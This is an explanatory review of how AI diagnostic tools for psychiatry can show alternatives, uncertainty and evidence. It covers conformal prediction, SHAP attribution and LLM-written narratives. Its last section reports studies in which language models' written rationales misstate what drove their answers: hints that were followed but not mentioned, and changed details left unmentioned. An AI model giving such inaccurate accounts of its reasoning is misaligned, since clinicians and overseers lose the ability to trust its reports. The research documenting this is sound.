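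Mohammadi and colleagues also interviewed 101 volunteers and had two psychologists judge what diagnosis, if any, each transcript supported. The psychologists judged that 58 transcripts supported no final diagnosis. The diagnostic program gave no final diagnosis for 39 of these but named one for the other 19. With simpler instructions, the model gave no final diagnosis for only 27 of the 58. For the other 43 transcripts, the program's first choice matched the psychologists' in 29, and its list included their choice in 37.

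The usefulness of a column for missing evidence depends on how well the system identifies what to look for. The psychologists read the same transcripts as the program, so neither could notice a question that the interviewer should have asked. The psychologists rated the full system's diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the simpler system's, at 3.53 against 3.68 out of 5.

Models may overlook a patient's treatments and medicines. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening of a published case report and the correct diagnosis, and let them request the findings that led to it. The models requested tissue results in 74 to 86% of the cases that had them, but treatments and medicines in only 6 to 24%. These were small or older models, and the cases came from specialties such as cancer and neurology. Still, the clinician needs a history of medicines for statement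 7, since corticosteroids could have caused the episode.

A system can also list alternatives that have little to do with the patient. A language model could end every report on a depressed patient with "consider bipolar disorder and thyroid disease", which would be correct but wouldn't help the clinician. An ablation test can detect this by removing statement 7. With the invented numbers, bipolar disorder should then fall from 0.80 to 0.15, or at least drop in the ranking. If the list stays the same, it does not reflect what this patient said. Some researchers look for unreported alternatives in a model's internal states, but the ablation test doesn't require access to those. A second check is to count, across many patients for whom the system's first choice was wrong, how often the alternatives included the right diagnosis.

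### Conformal prediction

Probabilities and tables leave open where the list should stop. *Conformal prediction* settles this by returning a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate chosen in advance. It works with any model that outputs probabilities, without changing the model. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, which applies it to heart disease, describes the procedure, given here with a small standard correction for sample size:

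1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.10.
2. Collect n patients whose labels are known and whom nobody used to train the model. They form the calibration set.
3. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little chance.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
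5. For a new patient, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new patient's data, C(X) the set and Y the true label. As *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) states, it assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The reasoning is short. With 99 calibration patients and one new one, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label.

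If the 90th of the 99 scores is 0.88, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12. For the invented patient, those are bipolar disorder and depression. Before statement 7, the set would have included the same two, with depression far more probable. The set doesn't show that their order has reversed, so a report should print the probabilities too. If the developer wants 95% coverage and the 95th score is 0.975, the threshold drops to 0.025. The set then includes all four diagnoses before statement 7 and all but grief afterwards.

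Results from other fields show that a model's single label can usually be right and still miss most cases of one diagnosis. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) used one model to sort people into Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism (a group of related disorders) and healthy controls. Its single label was right 89% of the time but identified only 53 of 513 records of atypical parkinsonism. Conformal sets built from the same probabilities included that diagnosis in 503 of the 513, with an average of 1.85 labels per set. A more cautious version included it in all 513, but its sets averaged 2.29 of the three possible labels, so they ruled out little.

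In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set of possible diagnoses still contained the correct one in 79.7% of the cases that the model got wrong. One breast cancer patient's set held three subtypes that differed in a particular protein, so the doctors knew which further test to order. Similarly, a psychiatrist who saw a set containing bipolar disorder and depression would know to look into what happened last spring.

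*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the coverage guarantee holds on average across the population, not necessarily for each individual or subgroup. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set of diseases B and D as meaning that the disease is one of the two with 95% probability, but that may not be true for a particular patient. Sets that include the right diagnosis for 90% of patients overall can still miss it for most patients with a past manic episode. Labels that are accurate overall can have the same problem.

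A developer can calibrate each group separately, but then needs enough patients in each. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on serious errors in three kinds of medical image. It could support an overall limit of 5% for two of them, but it could not support a 1% limit for any, because there were too few severe cases to prove that limit even with no errors. Proving a single 1% limit at the usual 95% confidence takes at least 299 error-free cases. Few clinics could find 299 patients with a confirmed manic episode that was initially overlooked.

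*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the promised rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can give poor coverage. With 99 patients in the calibration set and a target of 90%, coverage will usually fall between 83 and 95%. The same paper notes that the guarantee holds however bad the model is. A useless model can satisfy it by returning nearly every diagnosis for every patient, so the size of the sets of diagnoses matters as much as their coverage.

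Exchangeability between the calibration cases and new cases is doubtful in practice. A hospital may calibrate the tool on outpatients and then use it in the emergency department, or clinicians may use it only for puzzling cases. The guarantee also applies to the recorded label, so 90% of the time a 90% set contains the diagnosis the labelling clinicians would have written, whether or not they were right.

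Long lists also take time to work through. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reverses the method for settings such as diagnosis. The user sets a rule for the length of the list, and the method estimates the coverage that this length allows. A clinic could then ask for no more than three diagnoses and get an estimate of how often the list would include the correct one.

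### Rival diagnoses and disorders that occur together

The arithmetic above assumes that the patient has exactly one condition. This is right for major depressive disorder and bipolar disorder, which exclude each other under the DSM-5, but many other conditions can occur together. The patient could have bipolar disorder and an underactive thyroid, or be both grieving and depressed.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive diagnoses add up to 1, so evidence for one counts against the others. Disorders that can occur together each need a separate probability, and these may add up to more than 1. If the system treats these disorders as mutually exclusive, a positive thyroid test will appear to make bipolar disorder less likely, although the patient may need treatment for both conditions.

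A two-label set doesn't show whether a patient has one of the diagnoses or both. *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy* applied the method to normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Six people received an overlapping prediction. Four of them had a tissue sample taken during surgery, and three of the samples showed signs of Alzheimer's disease. Those three patients' overlapping predictions probably reflected two diseases rather than an undecided model. *MentalBench* also confuses the two situations when it counts a missing second diagnosis as a missed "comorbidity" (a disorder present alongside another), although its ambiguous cases are built from competing diagnoses. A report should therefore put "one of these" or "possibly both" beside any pair of diagnoses, and state what evidence would settle the question.

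### Evaluative AI

In every method so far, the system draws up the list of possible diagnoses, but Miller proposes giving the clinician control of it. He calls the usual design recommendation-driven, because the software gives an answer and then reasons for it. In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the clinician puts forward a hypothesis and the software returns the evidence for and against it, without making a recommendation. The software may help narrow the options or suggest new ones, but the clinician decides which to examine.

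Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to reach a few likely explanations, then look for evidence for and against each in turn. Explaining why the software chose diagnosis A doesn't help much with that, because the clinician is wondering whether the patient has A or B.

Miller's example is a tool for skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them. When the user selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. Miller suggests withholding the probabilities because people may fixate on the highest one, as they do on a recommendation.

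For the invented patient, the clinician might first propose major depressive disorder. The tool would return statements 1 to 5 in favour and statement 7 against. She might then propose bipolar disorder and learn that nobody has asked about mood, energy or medicines. The exchange works even if she had not thought of bipolar disorder at the start, because the evidence against her first idea leads her to it. It fails if the tool's filter has already removed the right diagnosis, or if its extraction step missed statement 7.

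Withholding probabilities also has a drawback, because depression at 0.15 and bipolar disorder at 0.80 would look equally likely on the screen. That seems a lot to hide from a clinician who has to decide what to prescribe today, though she could ask for the numbers after examining the evidence.

Miller recommends the approach for decisions that have serious consequences and allow time to explore. That fits a first psychiatric assessment better than a busy emergency shift. He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that some users may prefer a simple recommendation.

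### Do people decide better when they see alternatives?

Kornowicz tested Miller's idea with 375 members of the public in Germany. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income, with a bonus for accuracy. A lower Brier score means a more accurate estimate.

| Help from the software | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
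|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the extra time people took with the evidence was not. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence every time. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned about half as many facts about the person as people without help did, which suggests that they relied on the system for some of the thinking.

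This is a poor result for evaluative AI, but it isn't decisive, because the participants were not experts, there were only two possible answers, and the software was barely better than they were. Kornowicz also reports that Le and colleagues found the reverse in a similar experiment on house prices, where evidence for several hypotheses improved decisions without slowing them. Some of the evidence in that study was on screen from the start, which may matter more than the theory behind evaluative AI. Statement 7 is of little use if clinicians have to press a button to see it and a third of them don't.

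The main evidence for conformal sets is a preregistered experiment, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). It compared people who had no help, people who saw a list of fixed length, and people who saw a conformal set, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. The conformal sets improved people's decisions, but the participants weren't diagnosing patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also argues that nobody has defined the best way to use such a set. A clinician who sees "bipolar disorder or depression" doesn't know whether to treat the two as equally likely.

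None of these experiments involved psychiatrists. Mohammadi and colleagues, whose report comes closest to what a psychiatrist would use, say that its effect on clinicians' decisions, review time and patients has yet to be evaluated. A useful trial would give some clinicians a single label and others the full differential for the same interviews, including a few with a buried sentence like statement 7. It would record how many clinicians ask about mania and how long they take.

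## What do feature importance scores show a clinician?

A list of rival diagnoses doesn't show a clinician what moved the model towards its first choice. For classifiers and risk scores, developers usually try to show this with *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input, or feature, a number for its contribution to the output. A feature may be a questionnaire answer, a fact from the record or a single word. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP, the best-known method, on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

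### How SHAP divides a risk score

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk as 0.10 with no information about her, 0.20 given only that she sleeps badly, 0.40 given only that her mood is low, and 0.70 given both. Together the two findings raise the risk by 0.60. Each finding's share of that increase depends on which one the model receives first.

| Order | Sleep adds | Mood adds |
|---|---|---|
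| Sleep, then mood | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mood, then sleep | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

SHAP uses the averages, so sleep gets 0.20 and mood gets 0.40, which add up to 0.60. With more features, the method is the same: add them one at a time in every possible order, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average the changes. In symbols, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

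The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. For sleep, S is either empty or contains only mood, and each case has a weight of one half, which gives 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

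Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. Calculating the scores directly is slow because thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the scores or uses a shortcut designed for one kind of model.

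Averaging also hides how findings work together. Poor sleep alone adds 0.10 to the risk, and low mood alone adds 0.30. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the patient has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them. In an ablation test, removing poor sleep lowers the risk by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40, and removing low mood lowers it by 0.50. Those falls add up to 0.80, more than the whole rise, so they can't be read as shares of it. But the ablation test does show whether the model would still have flagged the patient without one finding, which the SHAP score does not.

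To score the words in a text, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies with some of the words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the weights as the scores. This sum only approximates the model, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may not explain the model accurately. Lundberg and Lee add that with LIME's usual settings the scores may not add up to the model's output.

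### Causes, criteria and treatment

A score of 0.20 for poor sleep means that the sleep entry raised the model's output. Poor sleep may have helped cause the patient's illness, the illness may have caused the poor sleep, or both may come from something missing from the model's data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attribution methods measure associations, and that interpreting these as causes requires assumptions that researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy. Changing the sleep entry would lower the model's output, but treating the patient's insomnia might not lower their risk by 0.20, or at all.

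A high score also does not mean that the patient meets a criterion. A score of 0.40 for low mood does not show how long the low mood has lasted. A feature can strongly affect a model's prediction without being a symptom. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) predicted which mental health patients would return to an emergency department within 30 days. The most important feature was the number of visits in the previous two months, which is a sensible predictor but does not show a psychiatrist what is wrong with the patient. Zhou and Geng warn against "decorative feature-importance plots" and want an output to show why the model flagged a young person and what action would be appropriate.

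Attribution has one advantage over evidence links, including those computed from attention, because SHAP can score every part of the input, even parts the output never mentions. If a classifier labelled the invented patient depressed, a score near zero for her statement about last spring would show that it had little effect on the label. The clinician would see this only if the display included low scores, and many displays show only the top few.

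### Baselines and correlated findings

Every score is a comparison with some reference group. In the worked example, the starting risk of 0.10 might be the model's average output for the general population. If the reference group were instead patients at a psychiatric clinic, the average might be 0.50, and the scores for sleep and mood would add up to only 0.20 for the same patient with the same risk of 0.70.

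A single feature's score also depends on the reference group. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score as the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose early waking is coded as 1, its absence as 0, and its weight is 0.7. If 30% of the reference group wake early, a patient who wakes early gets a score of 0.7 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.49. If 80% of them do, she gets 0.14. Both scores are correct, but a clinician who sees 0.14 may conclude that the model barely uses sleep data.

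Correlated findings cause a harder problem, because there are two ways to work out what the model would output without a finding. For example, suppose a model uses only sleep, and outputs 0.70 for people who sleep badly and 0.10 for everyone else. Half the reference group sleep badly, so the average output is 0.40. Those same people are always tired. A patient who sleeps badly and is tired gets 0.70, so the rise to explain is 0.30.

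- The *marginal* method fills in a missing finding from the reference group at large, whatever else is known about the patient. Sleep gets 0.30 and tiredness gets 0, which is true to the model, since it never uses tiredness.
- The *conditional* method fills it in from people who share the patient's known findings. Knowing that she is tired is then as good as knowing that she sleeps badly, and each gets 0.15.

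The marginal method also has a weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as sleeping badly but never being tired. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional method, but a common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent and so use the marginal method. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. Symptoms of depression are not independent, so two products could report different "SHAP" scores for the same patient and model.

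Different attribution methods disagree even more. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that two rankings of the same features typically had a correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes scores should publish the assumptions too. For a clinic, these include at least the reference group and how the software treats a missing finding.

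### CHiRPE

A chart of scores can be hard to read even with the right baseline. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design several ways of presenting SHAP scores and asked which ones clinicians could understand. Their system analyzes interview transcripts for signs of clinical high risk of psychosis, a phase that often precedes a psychotic disorder. The interviews use standard questions on 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness. The researchers had 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, collected at 24 sites. Trained research assistants had assigned the labels, 83.6% of which were "high risk" and the rest "healthy".

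The system works in four steps:

1. A program matches the interviewer's questions to the standard ones and cuts the transcript into symptom domains.
2. A language model rewrites each piece as a summary in the third person and then revises it.
3. A classifier labels each summary as high risk or healthy, and the majority decides the label for the transcript.
4. SHAP scores the words of the summaries, and the software combines these scores by sentence or by symptom domain.

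Fong and colleagues tried three classifiers, all more than 90% accurate. The published percentages fit a test set of 140 high-risk and 31 healthy transcripts, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have been right 82% of the time. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often a classifier wrongly flags healthy transcripts. BERT and MentalBERT were both 91.2% accurate, but by the same arithmetic, BERT wrongly flagged 4 of the 31 healthy transcripts and MentalBERT flagged 13. Versions without the first two steps did worse, but their percentages imply a different mix of transcripts, so it is uncertain how much those steps helped.

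Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants then rated seven formats from 1 ("not interpretable") to 5 ("very interpretable").

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bars for the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with words coloured by score | 2.50 |
| Bars for each symptom domain | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Short narrative with a quotation | 4.08 |
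| Symptom bars and a short narrative | 4.32 |
| Narratives for several symptoms | 4.21 |

The last four did clearly better than the first two but did not differ reliably from one another. Word scores did badly because they don't show how a word was used. If "sleep" has a high score in the invented patient's transcript, the clinician can't tell whether it refers to insomnia or to the three hours she needed last spring. Five raters also judged how well each format matched clinical reasoning and intuition. The results were similar, but five raters is a very small sample.

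These ratings show what clinicians like to read. The raters didn't have to use the explanations to make a diagnosis or spot a wrong label, so the ratings are not evidence that the explanations improve decisions. Only an experiment on clinicians' accuracy could provide that evidence. The questionnaire also described the system as more than 90% accurate and "very exciting", and invited the raters to become advisers on the paper. Fong and colleagues plan to test the system at the 24 sites next.

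SHAP may also contribute little to the popularity of these formats. In the narratives, the scores only determine which symptom is described, and another language model writes the description and picks the quotation. Clinicians may prefer a readable account of a patient to a bar chart. Researchers could test this by mixing in narratives about randomly chosen symptoms and seeing whether clinicians rate them lower.

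The text can also mislead. One sample narrative reports intense guilt "at least weekly", but the quotation under it is about dwelling on past problems and mentions neither guilt nor frequency. An automatic check marked 6.76% of the narratives' statements as contradicted. The sentence format shows only what pushed the output most towards "high risk", so it leaves out the evidence against that label, which the symptom bars include. Because SHAP scores the summaries, it can't reveal what the first language model left out of them. One rater asked whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary.

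### Turning scores into prose

Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, want to make this kind of translation central to mental health screening. They argue that in a 15-minute consultation, a SHAP plot only gives the clinician more data to interpret. In their design, a language model receives the scores, passages from clinical guidelines and the patient's history, then writes a short account of what the system found, why, on what evidence and with what confidence. The paper proposes this design but does not test it, and lists unfaithful and invented explanations among the risks.

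Its main example is the emergency department study by Ahmed and colleagues. Kandala and colleagues describe that study as assessing suicide risk, but it predicted return visits. Two experts checked 100 of the system's explanations against the records and the SHAP scores and found one error, a 92 that should have been 93. The model itself performed less well, with an AUC of 0.76, and its best version identified only about a third of the patients who returned. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations affected clinicians' decisions.

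Prose is easier to follow. In *NEURON* (2026), narratives scored 0.793 for how well they made sense, compared with 0.270 for raw SHAP output, and they still covered 94% of the total SHAP weight. But other tests found many more errors than Ahmed and colleagues did. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) checked 100 narratives about predictions such as diabetes, stroke and exam results. About 30 gave a wrong value, put the features in the wrong order or reversed a feature's direction. He and Martens chose the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement.

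Reversed directions are the most serious of these errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of the top features, while GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, did so for 71.2%. In 86% of the reversals, the language model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. GPT-4o-mini did this in 37 of 39 cases involving employees with one to five years' experience, apparently because it treated longer experience as better.

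Errors of this kind hide the problems an auditor is looking for. For example, the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. A SHAP score would have clearly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a language model that expected asthma to be dangerous might have written that asthma raised it, and the doctor would have had no reason to object.

Software can catch many such mistakes. He and Martens used one program to extract each feature's value, order and direction from the narrative and compare them with the SHAP table. Any errors were sent back for rewriting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3. When they added another program to make the text flow better, the order of the features became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Explanations based on guidelines also agreed less with SHAP in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified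 Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), though they were more specific to the patient. That comparison covered only 14 cases.

These checks also miss claims that go beyond the scores. For the patient in the worked example, a language model might write, "Her risk is high mainly because of low mood, and treating her insomnia would reduce it." The order and both directions are correct, and He and Martens don't count an unstated value as an error, so the sentence would pass. But it presents two associations as causes and recommends a treatment the model never evaluated. A safer sentence would be, "Compared with the average patient, low mood raised the model's estimate by 0.40 and poor sleep raised it by 0.20." A simple template can produce this sentence without a language model.

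## Is the model's written reasoning the cause of its answer?

Language models usually justify their answers with a written rationale instead of SHAP scores, and the rationale may not match what produced the answer. If a report on the invented patient cites "I wake at 4 am", that statement may have contributed to the label, or the model may have cited it because reports on depression usually mention early waking. Researchers can't tell which by reading the rationale, so they change something and run the model again.

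Researchers have seldom tested whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer on medical material. Jiang and colleagues divide clinical reasoning into six aspects and consider faithfulness the least well tested. They found only one clinical ablation study. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions with a fixed list of answers, which are much more structured than a psychiatric interview.

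### The ablation test and the hint test

To run an ablation test on a rationale, a tester removes each cited item from the input in turn and calculates

share of necessary items = items whose removal changes the answer / all items cited

Some researchers edit the rationale instead, by cutting a step or changing a word, and let the model continue from the edited version. The two methods test different things, because a label may depend on statement 3 in the transcript without depending on the model's sentence about that statement.

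In a hint test, the tester adds something that should not decide the answer, such as a claim that option B is correct. The tester then looks at the cases where the answer switches to B. The hint very probably caused the switch, so a complete rationale would mention it.

A psychiatric version of this test might add "The referring doctor suspects depression" to the transcript. If the label then changed from "uncertain" to "major depressive disorder" but the rationale listed only the patient's symptoms, the clinician would think she had an independent opinion when the model had partly repeated the referring doctor's.

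### How often does removing the evidence change the answer?

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. They used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the ablation test, each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and copied a passage from the question to support each one. The researchers then blanked out one passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10 to 12% of the steps.

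The researchers removed the passage that a step quoted, not the step itself, and sometimes the same information remained elsewhere. In their example, a baby has silver hair and repeated infections. They blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. If the model's answer doesn't change after that removal, we learn little about whether the infections mattered.

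Afolabi and colleagues also found that blanking out a passage corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, the rates were 31% and 5%. They take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, though not proof. However, ChatGPT-5 had answered only eight questions wrongly, so the 31% is based on very few cases. A model may also correct a wrong answer to a hard question because it gets a second attempt.

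*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 exam questions, though none was a leading commercial model of 2026. Each model cited five clinical concepts per question, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was highest for anatomy (31.8%) and lowest for symptoms (19.2%). The result for symptoms looks especially bad for a mental health model, because psychiatric diagnosis depends mainly on symptoms.

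The score may partly measure how unsure the model was. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 40% of the wrong answers but only 21% of the right ones. They suspect that the models often reach right answers by a shortcut and then add respectable reasons. The gap could also arise because easy questions usually contain several clues to the same answer, so losing one makes no difference, while almost any edit can change the answer of a model that is close to undecided. Consistent with this, removals changed answers more often on hard questions and for models that gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly.

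In the published example, GPT-4o-mini's answer reportedly changed after the researchers removed "DiGeorge syndrome" and again after they removed "hypoparathyroidism". Neither term appears in the case as printed, so it is unclear what they removed.

### Why removing one symptom at a time can mislead

The DSM-5 symptom count shows how a faithful explanation can fail an ablation test. A simple program could apply the count and cite every symptom it counted. The invented patient has exactly five symptoms, so removing any one of them changes the label, and the share of necessary items is 100%.

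If she also says, "I have hardly eaten for weeks," she has six symptoms. Removing any one leaves five, including at least one core symptom, so the label never changes. The share drops to 0%, even though the program still uses the same rule and counts every symptom.

| Symptoms, including both core symptoms | Single removals that change the label | Removals that always change the label | Combinations to test |
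|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | Any 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | Any 2 | 15 |
| 7 | 0 of 7 | Any 3 | 35 |
| 9 | 0 of 9 | Any 5 | 126 |

Averages over many patients can hide this. Imagine 100 depressed patients, 25 with exactly five symptoms and 75 with seven, all with both core symptoms. The program cites 650 symptoms in total, and only the 125 in the first group change the label when removed alone. That is 19%, the same share that Bolla and colleagues found for symptoms. I chose the numbers to match, so the example shows that a perfectly faithful explanation can produce a share of 19%, not that the six models were faithful.

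Both research teams accept part of this objection. Afolabi and colleagues say that removing one item at a time gives a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters, and Bolla and colleagues say that leftover clues can distort their score. Removing an item can also overstate its importance, because the gap makes the text read strangely or the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

A developer can design a better ablation test for a psychiatric tool:

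- Use patients who only just meet the symptom count, so that each symptom should matter.
- Remove every mention of a symptom, then remove symptoms in groups.
- Replace a statement with its opposite, such as "I sleep well", as well as deleting it.
- Run the unedited transcript several times, to see how often the label changes for no reason.
- Record the model's probability for the label, if it is available, because this may fall even when the label stays the same.

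SHAP would instead give each of the six symptoms an equal share of the credit.

### Wrong hints

Redundant evidence can't explain the results of the hint test. Afolabi and colleagues gave each question an extra line that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and asked the model for two to four sentences of reasoning.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Rationale mentioned the hint |
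|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The models had answered most of these questions correctly without the hint, so the hint clearly changed their answers. A program searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and may have missed subtler mentions. The short format also left little room to discuss the hint. It is less surprising that the models followed the hint, because developers train them to follow instructions and it came from the person asking.

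Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. Mentioning the hint would still help a clinician, who could then discount the answer.

A less obvious cue had almost no effect. When three worked examples all had B as the right answer, the models wrongly chose B on the next question in only 1 or 2% of cases. When Turpin and colleagues used a similar cue on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the rationales never mentioned the pattern. One cue may therefore affect a model's answers when another does not. A hospital should test the cues that its own records contain, such as an earlier diagnosis or the name of a specialist clinic.

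Developers have published similar results about their own models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In other researchers' tests, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the kind of hint, so no single figure describes how reliably a model's rationales disclose what it used.

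### Edited questions and damaged rationales

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, used several tests to audit 14 models on four sets of medical questions. In the first, they changed a clinical detail in the question, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "mild" to "severe", or an adult to a child. They then checked whether the new rationale mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. They could do this only for the 11 open models because they had not stored the commercial models' rationales.

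| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Rationale does not mention the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%. In one example, they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B again wrote about the acute form and gave the same drug. But two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5% of them. A doctor might also leave out a detail that made no difference to the answer.

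The 16.6% is harder to excuse because the answer changed but the rationale didn't mention the changed detail. This resembles a model using a hint without mentioning it, except that the detail was real clinical information.

In the second test, the researchers left the question unchanged and damaged the rationale, for example by cutting it short or replacing a decisive word. The model then continued from the damaged text. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. However, a model could still work out the answer again from the question. Accuracy can also stay level when individual answers change, if about as many become correct as become incorrect.

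Third, they asked nine open models to answer without any written reasoning. The models typically did about as well as before, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. For these models and questions, the written reasoning seems to have been mostly unnecessary. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't determine the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did determine the answer.

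Most of the open models were small, and exam questions often require only recall. A model that has to compare a long interview with the criteria for several disorders may need its written steps much more. None of these tests covers that case, which matters most for psychiatry.

### A brain scan that nobody supplied

The closest evidence from mental health concerns a different kind of cue. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) asked 12 open models to identify who was depressed from written clinical data on 701 people with active major depression and 1,071 healthy controls. In one version, the researchers said that MRI data were available but supplied no scan or measurements. In another, they falsely said that functional MRI data were included. In a third, they added an irrelevant passage about the weather.

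The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, for the two small models whose results changed most.

| Added to the clinical data | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| Mention of MRI | 0.728 | 0.480 |
| False mention of functional MRI | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| Passage about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 |

Mentioning a scan raised both models' scores sharply, even though it gave them no new information about any patient. The scores rose partly because the mention increased the models' probability of depression for patients and healthy people alike. Both models had probably been answering "depressed" far too rarely. A program that always answered "depressed" would have an F1 of about 0.57, well above either model's starting score. Qwen scored higher than that, at 0.728, so the mention must also have changed how Qwen used the clinical data, but the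 study doesn't establish how.

A mention of MRI changed the small models' answers. The larger models' scores changed little, but when these models received scan material, they cited it in their justifications even where their performance stayed the same. The scan material seems to have mainly changed the reasons they gave.

This also shows a weakness of the hint test. A rationale that cites the MRI would pass because it mentions the cue, but it presents the scan as evidence about the patient when the words alone may have changed the prediction. Replacing the patient's scan with an unrelated picture, in some cases a photograph of a dog, did not consistently make the predictions worse.

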